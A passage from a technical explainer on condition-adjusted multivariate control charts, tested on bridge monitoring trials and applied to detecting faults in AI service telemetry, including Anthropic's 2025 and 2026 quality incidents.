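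With φ = 0.75 and κ = 0.2, the factor is 4. T² for a healthy service then averages 8 instead of 2 and exceeds 9.21 in about 32% of hours. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, found a similar problem in simulations of a chart designed for independent readings. The chart's average run length in a healthy process was supposed to be 370 but fell sharply as the dependence between readings grew.

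One remedy is to predict each hour's scores from the previous hour's and monitor only the prediction errors, but the predictions then adapt to a lasting fault. With φ = 0.75, a fault that shifts a score by one standard deviation shifts the prediction error by 1.5 of its own standard deviations in the first hour, but by only 0.4 in every later hour. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues compared such a chart with one that used the original readings and a covariance matrix corrected for the dependence. The chart of original readings consistently performed better, although the simulations assumed normally distributed data with known parameters.

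The bridge researchers keep the original scores and find a limit that suits them by block resampling, the same block bootstrapping that they use for confidence intervals. Neumann describes the procedure:

1. Resample the healthy scores in one-day blocks to make a new sequence.
2. Run the chart on this sequence with a trial limit and count the readings before the first alarm.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and average the counts.
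4. Try other limits until the average equals the target.

*Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) uses overlapping blocks and otherwise follows much the same steps.

The effect on the limit can be large. For six conditional scores and a target of 370 hours, Neumann obtained a limit of 16.1 at κ = 1, 103.9 at κ = 0.2 and 162.2 at κ = 0.1. If the scores had been independent, more smoothing would have lowered the limit slightly. At κ = 1, independent, normally distributed scores would have needed a limit of 20.1. False alarms coming in groups could explain why Neumann's limit was lower, although one of the six scores was also clearly not normal.

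Resampling the scores makes more sense than resampling the raw metrics, because a random sequence of raw days would jump between summer and winter traffic, while conditional scores should behave the same way in every season. Each join between blocks still breaks the correlation across midnight, so an operator whose disturbances last several days should use week-long blocks.

Resampling cannot produce an hour with a larger distance than the largest in the reference period. On a chart of single readings, any limit above that distance therefore gives an infinite run length, and with a limit just below it, the run length depends on that one hour. A year of data can realistically support a target run length of 720 hours, but not one of several years.

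### Faults that change only the correlations

A fault may leave every average unchanged and alter only how the metrics vary together. Let Σ₀ be the healthy covariance matrix for the current conditions and Σ₁ the matrix with the fault. A squared distance rᵀΣ₀⁻¹r equals the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of Σ₀⁻¹rrᵀ. The average of rrᵀ is Σ₁, so the average squared distance is

E[d²] = tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁).

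Without a fault, this equals tr(I) = p, the number of metrics. If two metrics keep the same variances but their correlation changes from ρ₀ to ρ₁, it equals 2(1 − ρ₀ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₀²).

| Correlation | Average squared distance | Hours above 9.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1% |
| Falls from 0.8 to 0 | 5.6 | 19% |
| Rises from 0 to 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8% |

The chart works well when a correlation disappears, for example when clients stop resending failed requests, but much less well when one appears. Suppose two endpoints normally slow down independently, until a configuration error makes both wait for the same overloaded database. Their response times now rise and fall together, but the average squared distance stays at 2. If the endpoints had a correlation of 0.5 before the error, the faulty service would set off fewer alarms than the healthy one.

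The squared distance gives more weight to combinations of metrics that are rare in a healthy service, but it can miss a change in how metrics move together. When two metrics start to move together, joint movements become larger and opposite movements become smaller, and the two effects on the distance can cancel out. A MEWMA chart of the scores doesn't solve this, because the scores still average zero.

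### Charts for the covariance

Operators can close the gap by monitoring the covariance matrix of the conditional scores directly. In a healthy service, this matrix is the identity under all conditions, so operators need only one target matrix even though Σ(z) changes from hour to hour.

With one set of readings per hour, the monitor has to estimate the matrix from recent hours. Ajadi, Wang and Zwetsloot (2019), in *A Review of Dispersion Control Charts for Multivariate Individual Observations*, describe 30 papers on this problem. A widely cited solution is the multivariate exponentially weighted moving covariance (MEWMC) chart, which Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao published in 2008. It averages the products of the scores and compares the result with the identity matrix I:

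Sᵢ = λsᵢsᵢᵀ + (1 − λ)Sᵢ₋₁, starting from S₀ = I

cᵢ = tr(Sᵢ) − log det(Sᵢ) − p

The statistic c is zero when S equals the identity matrix and positive otherwise, so it responds to both increases and decreases in variation. If S matched the true covariance of the scores exactly, c would be 2.5 for the correlation that fell from 0.8 to 0, 1.0 for the one that rose from 0 to 0.8, and 0.8 for the one that rose from 0.5 to 0.9. With λ = 0.1, S is about as precise as an estimate from 19 independent hours, so c averages about 0.16 in a healthy service. All three faults should raise c well above that level, although the chart needs many hours to detect them reliably.

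Simpler statistics miss some changes. *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes*, a review by Ebadi, Chenouri and colleagues (2020), explains that the trace ignores covariances and that the determinant can stay the same if some variation increases and other variation decreases. For instance, if one score's variance doubles and another's halves, the determinant is still 1. Charts based on the trace add little here because the trace of ssᵀ is the squared distance. Averaging the squared distance over time can reveal a small general increase in variation, but not a new correlation that leaves the average at 2.

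An older chart by Healy, from 1987, also works directly with the squared distance. It looks for a fault that multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a constant C and adds up the excess over a reference value K:

Tᵢ = max(0, Tᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ² − K), where K = p log(C) · C/(C − 1)

For two metrics and a doubling of all variances, K is 2.8. A healthy service averages 2, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. With the fault, the average is 4, so the sum rises by about 1.2 per hour until it crosses the limit. This chart suits faults that make the whole service erratic, but it has the same weakness in detecting new correlations.

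A covariance chart can also signal when only the mean has shifted, because moving a score's mean from 0 to 2 adds 4 to its average square. Ebadi and colleagues describe a version that first subtracts a running estimate of the mean from the scores. The MEWMA chart can then monitor the mean while the covariance chart monitors the covariance. The separation is imperfect because a MEWMA chart also reacts to larger variances.

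After an alarm, the engineer will want to know which metrics changed. Another chart reviewed by Ajadi and colleagues measures changes on the diagonal of S separately from changes elsewhere, to distinguish variances from correlations. This works for the scores, but the result may not apply to the metrics. For example, if two metrics on the same scale have a correlation of 0.8 and it falls to zero, their principal component scores remain uncorrelated, but the variances of those scores change from 1 and 1 to 0.56 and 5. The chart would show a change in variance although only a correlation had changed. Ebadi and colleagues mention a related objection to charts that look for changes in just a few entries of the matrix, which is that standardising the data can spread a small change over many entries. To find the cause, the engineer should calculate the covariance matrix of the adjusted metrics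 for the hours before the alarm and compare it with the pooled matrix.

Published limits for covariance charts are unreliable for an AI service because most of the papers assume independent, normally distributed readings and treat the healthy mean and covariance as known. These charts average squares and products, which makes them more sensitive to occasional extreme readings than charts that average the scores. The operator can use block resampling here too, running the single-reading, MEWMA and covariance charts on the same resampled sequences. She then raises the three limits until the first alarm from any chart comes after 720 hours on average. Setting each chart to 720 hours separately would produce a false alarm from one of the three about every 240 hours, if their false alarms were unrelated.

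## What the bridge trials found

A monitor that adjusts for both the mean and the covariance should raise false alarms at about the same rate in all conditions and miss fewer faults. Researchers have tried this on two bridges in service, where a retrofit on one and sandbags on the other stood in for damage. On a third bridge, they studied only how temperature affects healthy readings.

### The Munich Test Bridge

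The Munich Test Bridge is a 30-metre steel and concrete structure on a university campus. Neumann and colleagues analysed about three weeks of readings from spring 2022, taken at temperatures from −5 °C to 20 °C. Almost all the correlations between sensors changed with temperature, more so for acceleration and strain than for tilt.

Engineers who have no temperature record often run a principal component analysis on the raw readings and discard the first component or two, assuming that temperature causes most of the variation. In the Munich strain data, the first component followed temperature almost linearly, but the second, third and fourth also varied with it, so discarding one component would have left much of the temperature effect in the data. The conditional scores, by contrast, had nearly constant standard deviations and correlations close to zero at all temperatures.

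The strain data contain almost 1.8 million readings, one per second, but they cover only about 21 days of weather. The measurement campaign also included four damage scenarios: extra masses, a failed bolt, a failed brace and a settling support. Neumann and colleagues used only the healthy data, so their analysis doesn't show whether the adjustment would have helped detect any of the four.

### KW51: false alarms

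The KW51 bridge carries two railway tracks between Leuven and Brussels. Neumann and colleagues used hourly values of eight of its vibration frequencies, with steel temperature as the only operating condition. They took the first 200 recorded days, starting in October 2018, as the reference period. They calculated the squared Mahalanobis distance in three ways and applied a limit of 20 to each. If the frequencies are normally distributed, 1% of healthy readings should cross this limit. The table gives the false alarm rates.

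| Correction | Below 2 °C | Above 2 °C | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Mean only | 25.8% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Mean and covariance | 5.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

In cold weather, the full correction produced 23 false alarms, compared with 103 for mean-only correction. In milder weather it doubled the false alarm rate, because the pooled covariance matrix had made the test too lenient there. Because cold hours were rare, the overall rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The main benefit was that false alarms were no longer concentrated in cold weather.

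None of the overall rates came close to 1%. Neumann and colleagues suspect that unmeasured conditions also affect the frequencies. The published rates are slightly inconsistent. The first two rows imply that 13% to 14% of the readings came from below 2 °C. With that share, the overall rate for the full correction would be about 3.5%, not 4.0%.

The cold-weather result rests on about 400 hourly readings, or 17 days' worth, from a single winter. Many may come from one cold spell, since *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) notes outlying values of one of the eight frequencies between January 18 and February 2, 2019. Neumann and colleagues tested each reading against a model fitted without it, but they kept the hours just before and after, which had nearly the same temperature and probably similar frequencies. The model was therefore fitted to most of the cold spell they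 tested it on. A second winter would have been a harder test, but the retrofit began before then.

Missing data are another weakness. *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) reports 200 daily records of the bridge's frequencies, of which only 129 have a value for every hour. Neumann and colleagues filled the gaps with straight lines between the neighbouring values. The filled values lack the usual scatter from hour to hour, and frequencies that share a gap move together artificially, so the filling could distort the variances and correlations that the method estimates. An AI operator with gaps in the logs would do better to leave those hours out.

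The correlations between natural frequencies do seem to change with temperature. In *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies*, the 95% intervals for the correlations around 0 °C do not overlap with those around 10 °C, although the intervals in the cold are probably somewhat too narrow. Above 17 °C, the data are sparse and the intervals are wide.

### KW51: the retrofit

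The retrofit lasted from May 15 to September 27, 2019, so much of it probably took place at temperatures with few reference readings. In the later part of the series, which includes the start of the retrofit, 8.8% of readings crossed the limit with the full correction, compared with about 6.7% with the standard covariance, whether or not the mean was corrected. Neumann and colleagues interpret the higher rate as a higher probability of detection.

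The margin of 2.1 percentage points is small. In healthy readings above 2 °C, the alarm rate was 1.6 points higher with the full correction than with mean-only correction. If the same difference applied in this later stretch, only about half a point of the margin would be evidence of better detection.

It is also unclear which readings the percentages cover. Neumann and colleagues count from a dashed line in their chart, but the caption describes only a solid line at the end of the reference period and a dotted line at the start of the retrofit. The count may therefore include several weeks before the retrofit began, and the retrofit changed the structure only gradually, so neither percentage is the share of altered readings that the method caught.

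A fairer comparison would set each method's limit so that both raise equally many false alarms at similar temperatures, then count the alarms during the retrofit. The trial does suggest that the full correction did not hide the retrofit, because the distances during the work were about as large with the correction as without it.

### Sandbags on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge

The load test on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge near Hamburg provides stronger evidence. The bridge is a 50-metre concrete structure over a motorway. From February 22, 2024, researchers loaded its midpoint with sandbags weighing 680 kg for ten days, 1,420 kg for the next ten and 2,160 kg for ten more.

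Köhncke, Mendler and colleagues estimate the bridge's mass at 1,670 tonnes in *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), so the bags added only 0.04% to 0.13%. The natural frequencies hardly changed, which makes the test demanding. However, the sand added weight without weakening the bridge, so it was not actual damage.

In April 2026 Neumann compared three ways of removing the effect of temperature from hourly readings of six strain sensors: two older methods, which discard the first principal component or correct only the mean, and the full correction. The reference period ran from July 2, 2023 to February 17, 2024. The table shows the results for four settings of the MEWMA chart's smoothing parameter κ. The chart averages over more hours when κ is smaller. Detection is the share of readings under load that crossed the limit.

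| κ | False alarms, first component discarded | False alarms, mean only | False alarms, full correction | Detection, both older methods | Detection, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 0% | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0% | 75.7% |
| 1 | 85 | 92 | 21 | 0% | 64.1% |

At κ = 0.1, the setting with the best detection, the full correction gave the most false alarms. But the false alarm counts are less informative than the detection rates, because Neumann set each method's limit to produce the same average run length on healthy data. With a target of 720 hours, any method should give seven or eight false alarms in a reference period of about 5,400 hours. The counts are higher at κ = 1, probably because false alarms on a chart of single readings come in clusters.

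The limits help explain the difference in detection. At κ = 0.2 they were 175.9 with the first component discarded, 165.9 with mean-only correction and 125.0 with the full correction. Both older methods had false alarms during cold weather in early December. The cold probably raised their limits, and no reading under load then crossed them. In the same way, weekend variation can make an alarm limit too loose for weekdays.

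How much the full correction helps depends on the limit, and the published details about the limit conflict. Neumann gives a target run length of 720 hours in the methods description but 1,000 hours in the results. In an earlier analysis of the same load test, published in 2025, Neumann used a target of 370 hours and found detection rates of 93% to 100% with the full correction and 0% to 25% with the older methods. At κ = 1, the full correction's detection rate was 93% in the earlier analysis and 64% in the later one.

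The 2025 results for mean-only correction are also hard to reconcile. Neumann writes that at κ = 0.2 it exceeded its limit almost continuously under the heaviest load, which was in place for a third of the test, yet lists a detection rate of only 8.6%. The full correction performed much better than the older methods in both analyses, but their 0% is not necessarily a fixed property.

### Could something else have set off the alarm?

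Only 106 fault-free hours, about four days, separated the reference period from the first sandbag. Even if the monitor raised no alarms in that time, this would only rule out false alarm rates above roughly 3% per hour, and the evidence is weaker than that because neighbouring hours are so alike. The false alarms in the table come from the reference period, which Neumann also used to fit the model and set the limits.

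This leaves room for another explanation. Reference data were sparse between 10 °C and 15 °C, and the full correction gave false alarms in mid-October at around 10 °C. Köhncke and colleagues report that the structure's daily mean temperature ranged from about 5 °C to 16 °C over the two-month loading campaign, of which Neumann analysed the first month. Temperature and load also changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. In addition, a sensor at one of the expansion joints read about 2 mm low for the first six days of loading, with no matching change in temperature.

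The sandbags are still the most likely cause, since the chart rose highest under the heaviest load. The best check would have been to remove the bags and see whether the alarm stopped, but the researchers moved them to another part of the bridge, and Neumann's analysis ends that day.

### Comparing the estimators

In June 2026 Neumann and colleagues used the same load test to compare ways of estimating Σ(z), with structure temperature, asphalt temperature and humidity as the operating conditions. They ended the reference period on February 1, which left three weeks of healthy readings before the first sandbag. They used ten-minute averages and a limit that 0.1% of reference readings crossed.

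In those three weeks, which contain about 2,900 ten-minute readings, the additive model gave 13 false alarms (about 0.4%) and the additive model with interactions gave 65 (about 2.2%). Even the better model gave more than four times as many false alarms as intended. These figures are probably a better guide to live monitoring than the earlier ones, because they come from healthy readings that were not used to fit the models.

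The model with interactions also flagged fewer of the readings taken under load. Its first alarm came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the additive model's, but this delay may mean little, because the car and trailer that brought the sandbags may have set off the additive model's alarm.

Neumann and colleagues suggest that the extra false alarms came from combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the reference period. A model with interactions needs data for the combinations themselves, unlike the purely additive model. If the reference data contain no cold, dry hours, the model's estimates of the mean and covariance for those conditions can be far off, and a reading from a healthy bridge may look extreme.

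More data from the same place may not fill such gaps, because some combinations of conditions rarely occur. In their study of temperature and humidity on KW51, Neumann and colleagues point out that hot, very humid weather is rare in Belgium.

The ranking was different on KW51, where the June 2026 comparison used temperature and humidity as conditions:

- **Random forest:** It gave the most alarms after the retrofit began, and the first of them came one to three days earlier than with the other methods. With the lower of two limits, it also gave a small cluster of false alarms around the end of January 2019.
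- **Additive models and neural network:** They gave somewhat fewer alarms after the retrofit began, but possibly also fewer false ones before it.
- **Kernel estimator:** It gave far fewer alarms after the retrofit began than the other methods did.

The forest had been the least accurate method in the same paper's simulation. For KW51, Neumann and colleagues consider the forest, the neural network and the additive model with interactions good compromises, although adding interactions had worked badly on the concrete bridge. They had only four months of training data for KW51 because some temperature and humidity readings were missing. They also show the results as charts without counts, so an operator can't pick an estimator from these rankings. The comparison left out mean-only correction, so it doesn't add to the evidence that adjusting the covariance improves detection.

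### What carries over to AI services

These trials tested the methods on bridges and simulated data. None used telemetry from an AI service or any other computer system, so they provide no false alarm or detection rates for AI monitoring.

The mechanism should carry over, because it depends only on the variation in the data. The overall gain could be larger than on KW51. Only about one reading in seven there was cold, while weekends, when a service's metrics may vary more, make up 29% of the hours in a week. The gain could also be smaller if the operator has already corrected for user mix and counting noise and little other variation is left.

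Unseen conditions will probably be a bigger problem for an AI service than for a bridge. A bridge goes through a similar range of temperatures every year, whereas a growing service keeps reaching numbers of users it has never had before, often with a new mix of customers. Past conditions can also matter. Köhncke and colleagues found that the concrete's temperature lags behind the air's, so the current air temperature alone doesn't determine how the bridge responds. Similarly, a queue of requests depends on traffic in the previous hour as well as the current one.

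The detection rates do not carry over to deployed AI systems. The sandbags stayed in place for ten days, while a software bug may affect only some requests, come and go, or change the operating conditions themselves. The KW51 retrofit was a large change, and Neumann and colleagues left smaller changes for future work. The sandbags were a small change, but all the hourly readings with them in place come from one load test on one bridge.

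The trials also come from one group of researchers, centred on Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, who developed the full correction and implemented the older methods they compared it with. Other teams can check much of the work because the KW51 data, the code for the June 2026 analysis of that bridge, and the measurements from the Hamburg load test are public. The complete reference data for the Hamburg bridge are available only on request, and the bridge's operator requires a cooperation agreement.

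## Faults the adjustment hides

Some faults escape a conditional monitor however well its operator fits it. The reason lies in what the monitor tests. Let m(z) and Σ(z) be the conditional mean and covariance of the metrics in the reference period. If nothing has changed, the monitoring period satisfies the same two equations:

E[x | z] = m(z) and Cov(x | z) = Σ(z)

An alarm is evidence that at least one of the method's assumptions no longer holds. Without an alarm, we know only that the metrics look much as they did under the same conditions in the reference period. Users may be getting poor service now, and may have been getting it then too.

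Adjusting for outside conditions matters less for a bridge than for an AI service. *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* points out that temperature and similar conditions mainly affect a bridge's behaviour, and hence the sensor readings, but not necessarily the bridge's condition. A drop in vibration frequency on a hot day harms nobody, so engineers can subtract the effect and ignore it. An AI service's error rate can be a symptom of a fault, but it also measures harm directly, because every failed request affects the person who sent it, whatever the cause.

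### Explained changes can still do harm

For example, a service might handle requests in two languages, failing on 2% of requests in the first and 10% in the second. The second language makes up 10% of traffic, so the total error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Then the product becomes popular in another country, and the second language's share rises to 40%. The total error rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

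At 100,000 requests an hour, failures rise from 2,800 to 5,200. A monitor that conditions on language predicts this rate, so the remainder is zero and it raises no alarm. That is the right result for a test for new bugs, because neither language group gets worse service than before. But nearly twice as many requests fail, and 4,000 of the 5,200 that fail are in the second language.

The remedy is a separate limit on the total error rate, with no adjustment for conditions. The operator has to decide how much failure is acceptable, for example 4% averaged over a day, because past data can only show how much was usual. It also helps to report the total in three parts, where z₀ is the usual mix in the reference period:

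x = m(z₀) + [m(z) − m(z₀)] + [x − m(z)]

In the example, this is 5.2 = 2.8 + 2.4 + 0. A large middle term is a reason to improve the service in the second language, and a large last term is a reason to look for a bug.

A limit on the total error rate cannot replace the conditional monitor. Suppose the second language's share falls to 5% while a bug raises the first language's error rate from 2% to 2.42%. The total stays at 2.8%, but the conditional model predicts 2.4%, so the bug leaves a remainder of 0.4 points. A limit on the total can also miss failures in small groups. If a language makes up 1% of traffic, every request in it could fail and the total would rise by no more than one point. The operator therefore also needs a limit for each important group.

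American health officials face a similar problem when they compare hospitals. ASPE, a policy office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that patients with social risk factors had worse outcomes on many quality measures. Adjusting for those factors makes hospitals less likely to lose money for treating disadvantaged patients, but it can also excuse poor care. In *Adjusting quality measures for social risk factors can promote equity*, Nerenz, Austin and colleagues call the adjustment controversial but argue that it should be the default when both sides have valid empirical arguments.

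HealthPayerIntelligence's *Social Risk Adjustment Promotes Health Equity In Value Based Care* describes a way to tell whether adjustment masks differences in quality. It does not if disadvantaged patients do worse than other patients of the same hospital and hospitals otherwise differ little, but it may if there are large differences between hospitals.

An AI operator can make the same comparison between endpoints. Suppose most requests in the second language go to endpoint A. If those requests fail 10% of the time at every endpoint, the failures are linked to the language. If requests in the first language also fail 10% of the time at endpoint A, that endpoint is probably faulty, and adjusting for language would partly hide the fault.

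### Faults in the reference period

If a fault lasts throughout the reference period and shifts the metrics by δ, the fitted mean becomes m(z) + δ. The monitor then raises no alarm while the fault continues. The first alarm may come when somebody fixes the fault, because the squared distance is the same for a shift in either direction.

An intermittent fault also widens the limits. If it adds δ to the metric in a fraction f of the reference hours, independently of the conditions, it raises the fitted mean by fδ and the fitted variance by f(1 − f)δ². Suppose the error rate of a healthy service has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a bug adds 1 point in 10% of the reference hours. The fitted mean is then 0.1 points too high, and the fitted standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.09) ≈ 0.36 points instead of 0.2.

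When the bug returns, the error rate averages 0.9 points above the fitted mean. That is 2.5 fitted standard deviations instead of 5, so a limit of three standard deviations misses the bug in about four hours out of five. With a limit at the 99.9th percentile of the reference data, the error rate crosses the limit in only about 1% of faulty hours, because the highest 0.1% of all reference hours are the highest 1% of the faulty ones.

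A bug that always occurs at peak load is even harder to find. Because the bug is always present at peak load (f = 1), it adds nothing to the variance there. The model learns to predict a higher error rate whenever the service is busy, as if the bug were an ordinary effect of load.

One of the bugs that Anthropic described in September 2025 could have become part of a baseline in this way. It was in the compiler for Google's TPU chips and affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the bug until the company removed the workaround in August 2025.

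Batches often grow with traffic, so bad answers from such a bug could rise and fall with load. If the bug had been active throughout the reference period, a monitor that conditions on load might have treated those answers as normal. This is an inference, since Anthropic did not say what times of day the bug occurred.

Before accepting a reference period, the operator can plot each fitted mean against each condition and ask what mechanism would explain the curve. Response time would naturally rise with load, but a fall in answer quality is harder to explain. Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If quality scores drop at peak hours in a service with that policy, the operator has reason to investigate before fitting the model. A conditional model would also absorb the daily rhythm that Tschisgale and Wulff found in GPT-4o's physics scores,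 although nobody has established its cause.

The operator should also remove known incidents from the reference data, with a margin on either side because the recorded dates may be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. This appears to be the compiler bug that, according to the postmortem, Anthropic deployed on August 25 and rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the log's list of affected models until September 12, so an operator who cleaned the data on September 9 would have kept that model's faulty hours.

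### Loose limits where normal variation is wide

Neumann and colleagues note that the KW51 bridge's frequencies vary much more in cold weather. The full correction allows for that variation, which reduced false alarms on the bridge but also makes real damage harder to detect in the cold.

In the invented service whose metrics vary more at weekends than on weekdays, the adjustment can delay the detection of a fault. A limit of three standard deviations on the error rate is 0.6 points on weekdays and 1.8 at weekends. A bug that adds 0.6 points pushes the error rate over the limit in half of weekday hours and about 2% of weekend hours. If hours are independent, the average wait for an alarm is two hours on weekdays and 44 at weekends, which is nearly the whole weekend.

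With mean-only correction, the bug would raise an alarm in 21% of weekend hours. But the healthy service raises one in 7% of those hours, so an engineer would have little reason to take such an alarm seriously. Either method gives only weak evidence of a small fault at weekends, although the fault harms users no less then.

Correlations can loosen the limits further. Suppose a bug adds 1.2 points to the error rate and 2 points to the retry rate. This shift has a squared distance of 41 on a weekday but only 4.4 at weekends, partly because the two rates normally rise together then.

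Smoothing can make the limit too loose in some conditions. Schlumbohm and colleagues warn that a large bandwidth may obscure relevant changes in a structure. Suppose the standard deviation jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 points when the number of users passes 8,000. A kernel estimate at 8,000 users averages the variances on both sides, giving a standard deviation of about 0.45. Just below the jump, a limit of three standard deviations is then about 1.3 points instead of 0.6.

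Neither the KW51 retrofit nor the sandbag test took place in freezing weather, so the bridge trials don't show how much damage the looser limits would hide in the cold. Allowing for more variation in some conditions permits a tighter limit in others. The sandbag test shows the benefit, because only the full correction detected the extra weight in Neumann's 2026 comparison.

An operator can recover some sensitivity at weekends by measuring more causes of the variation, averaging over more hours, or running more test prompts. Misuse is also harder to detect when normal use varies widely.

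### Faults that the metrics miss

At 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the company posted its first notice at 17:29 (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). Almost any monitor of error rates would have caught this outage, with or without an adjustment for conditions.

An exception would be an outage that also stops the service from recording its operating conditions, z, because the monitor cannot calculate a distance without them. Neumann lists this as a limitation of the method and reports that infrequent temperature readings on the Hamburg bridge led to unreliable adjusted data or none at all. The monitor should therefore raise a separate alarm when z is missing.

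Faults in answer quality take much longer to find. Anthropic's two postmortems describe six of them, three in its infrastructure in 2025 and three in its coding product in 2026. The last column of the table is inference, because Anthropic has not published the telemetry needed to test it.

| Problem | Dates | Traffic affected | Would a conditional monitor have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Aug 5 to Sep 4, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests; 16% in the worst hour | Yes, with a routing metric; otherwise doubtful |
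| Corrupted output | Aug 25 to Sep 2, 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Probably, with a count of unexpected characters |
| Compiler bug | Aug 25 to Sep 12, 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Probably not |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Mar 4 to Apr 7, 2026 | Claude Code users on the default setting | Yes, but it would have looked like an intended change |
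| Lost reasoning history | Mar 26 to Apr 10, 2026 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | Probably, with a metric for cache misses |
| Limits on answer length | Apr 16 to Apr 20, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Shorter answers, yes; lower quality, probably not |

(The end dates for the first and third rows are those of the first fix and the last rollback. The corrected routing took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms.)

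### The infrastructure bugs of 2025

Suppose that sending a short request to a server meant for very long ones made a retry ten percentage points more likely. With 0.8% of requests affected, the retry rate would rise by 0.08 points, far too little to notice. The share grew after a routine load balancing change on August 29, and in the worst hour it would have added 1.6 points. For the service with the weekday and weekend figures above, that is 3.2 standard deviations on a weekday but only 1.6 at a weekend, and the worst hour fell on Sunday, August 31.

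A direct metric, the share of short requests that reach long-context servers, would have worked much better. This share should be close to zero in a healthy service, so 80 such requests out of 10,000 would stand out on the first day. But somebody would have had to think of it before the bug existed, and to treat it as a metric rather than a condition.

An average over requests also hides how unevenly a fault affects users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. A per-conversation metric, such as the share of conversations with three or more retries, would respond more strongly to failures that affect the same people repeatedly.

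The corrupted output included syntax errors in code as well as the stray Thai and Chinese characters. In a healthy service, such characters should be very rare in answers to English prompts, so even a modest increase would be visible. The operator would have to exclude prompts that gave a reason to use another script, such as translation requests, because they would raise the count. Anthropic has not published how often the corruption occurred, so it is unclear how soon the count would have crossed a limit.

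The compiler bug had no such clear symptom. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution. An intermittent bug should make quality scores more variable. A covariance chart could in principle detect this, but only if the scores were precise and frequent.

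Anthropic didn't have such scores. Its evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Adjusting for traffic and user mix would not have fixed this, because it doesn't remove the noise from running too few tests.

The postmortem gives other reasons for the delay. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change. A monitor with a metric for misrouted requests might have helped most with this last problem, by showing engineers when the change occurred and which metric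 to check.

### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the models. The first came in March, when the company deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before acting, because long waits made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits.

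A conditional monitor would probably have flagged the shorter response times at once. But reducing them was the purpose of the change, so an engineer could reasonably have dismissed the alarm. As in the language example, a change with a known cause still did harm. Anthropic reversed the decision after users said they preferred higher intelligence.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

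This bug did leave a trace in ordinary telemetry. Each deletion changed text the service had cached for reuse, so the requests that followed missed the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A cache miss is normal on the first request after a long break but not on every request after that. A metric for cache misses on those later requests would probably have risen soon after March 26.

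An average over all sessions could hide the same rise. Such averages can be coarse. For example, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's status page, states that the availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' availability may differ.

The third change told the models to keep their final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Answer length would have dropped immediately, again as intended. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

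Hourly tests would have needed a large sample to detect a drop of that size. If coding scores vary as much as Tschisgale and Wulff's physics scores (standard deviation 0.26) and the drop was 0.03, a monitor with a limit of three standard errors would need about 680 runs an hour for an even chance of an alarm in any given hour. The new Opus 4.7 model also launched on the same day as the instruction, so it had no earlier period of normal use to serve as a reference.

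### Signals in one user's logs

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that some measurable behaviour changed. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), posted on GitHub, presents an analysis that Claude produced from the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo. Between early February and mid-March, the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

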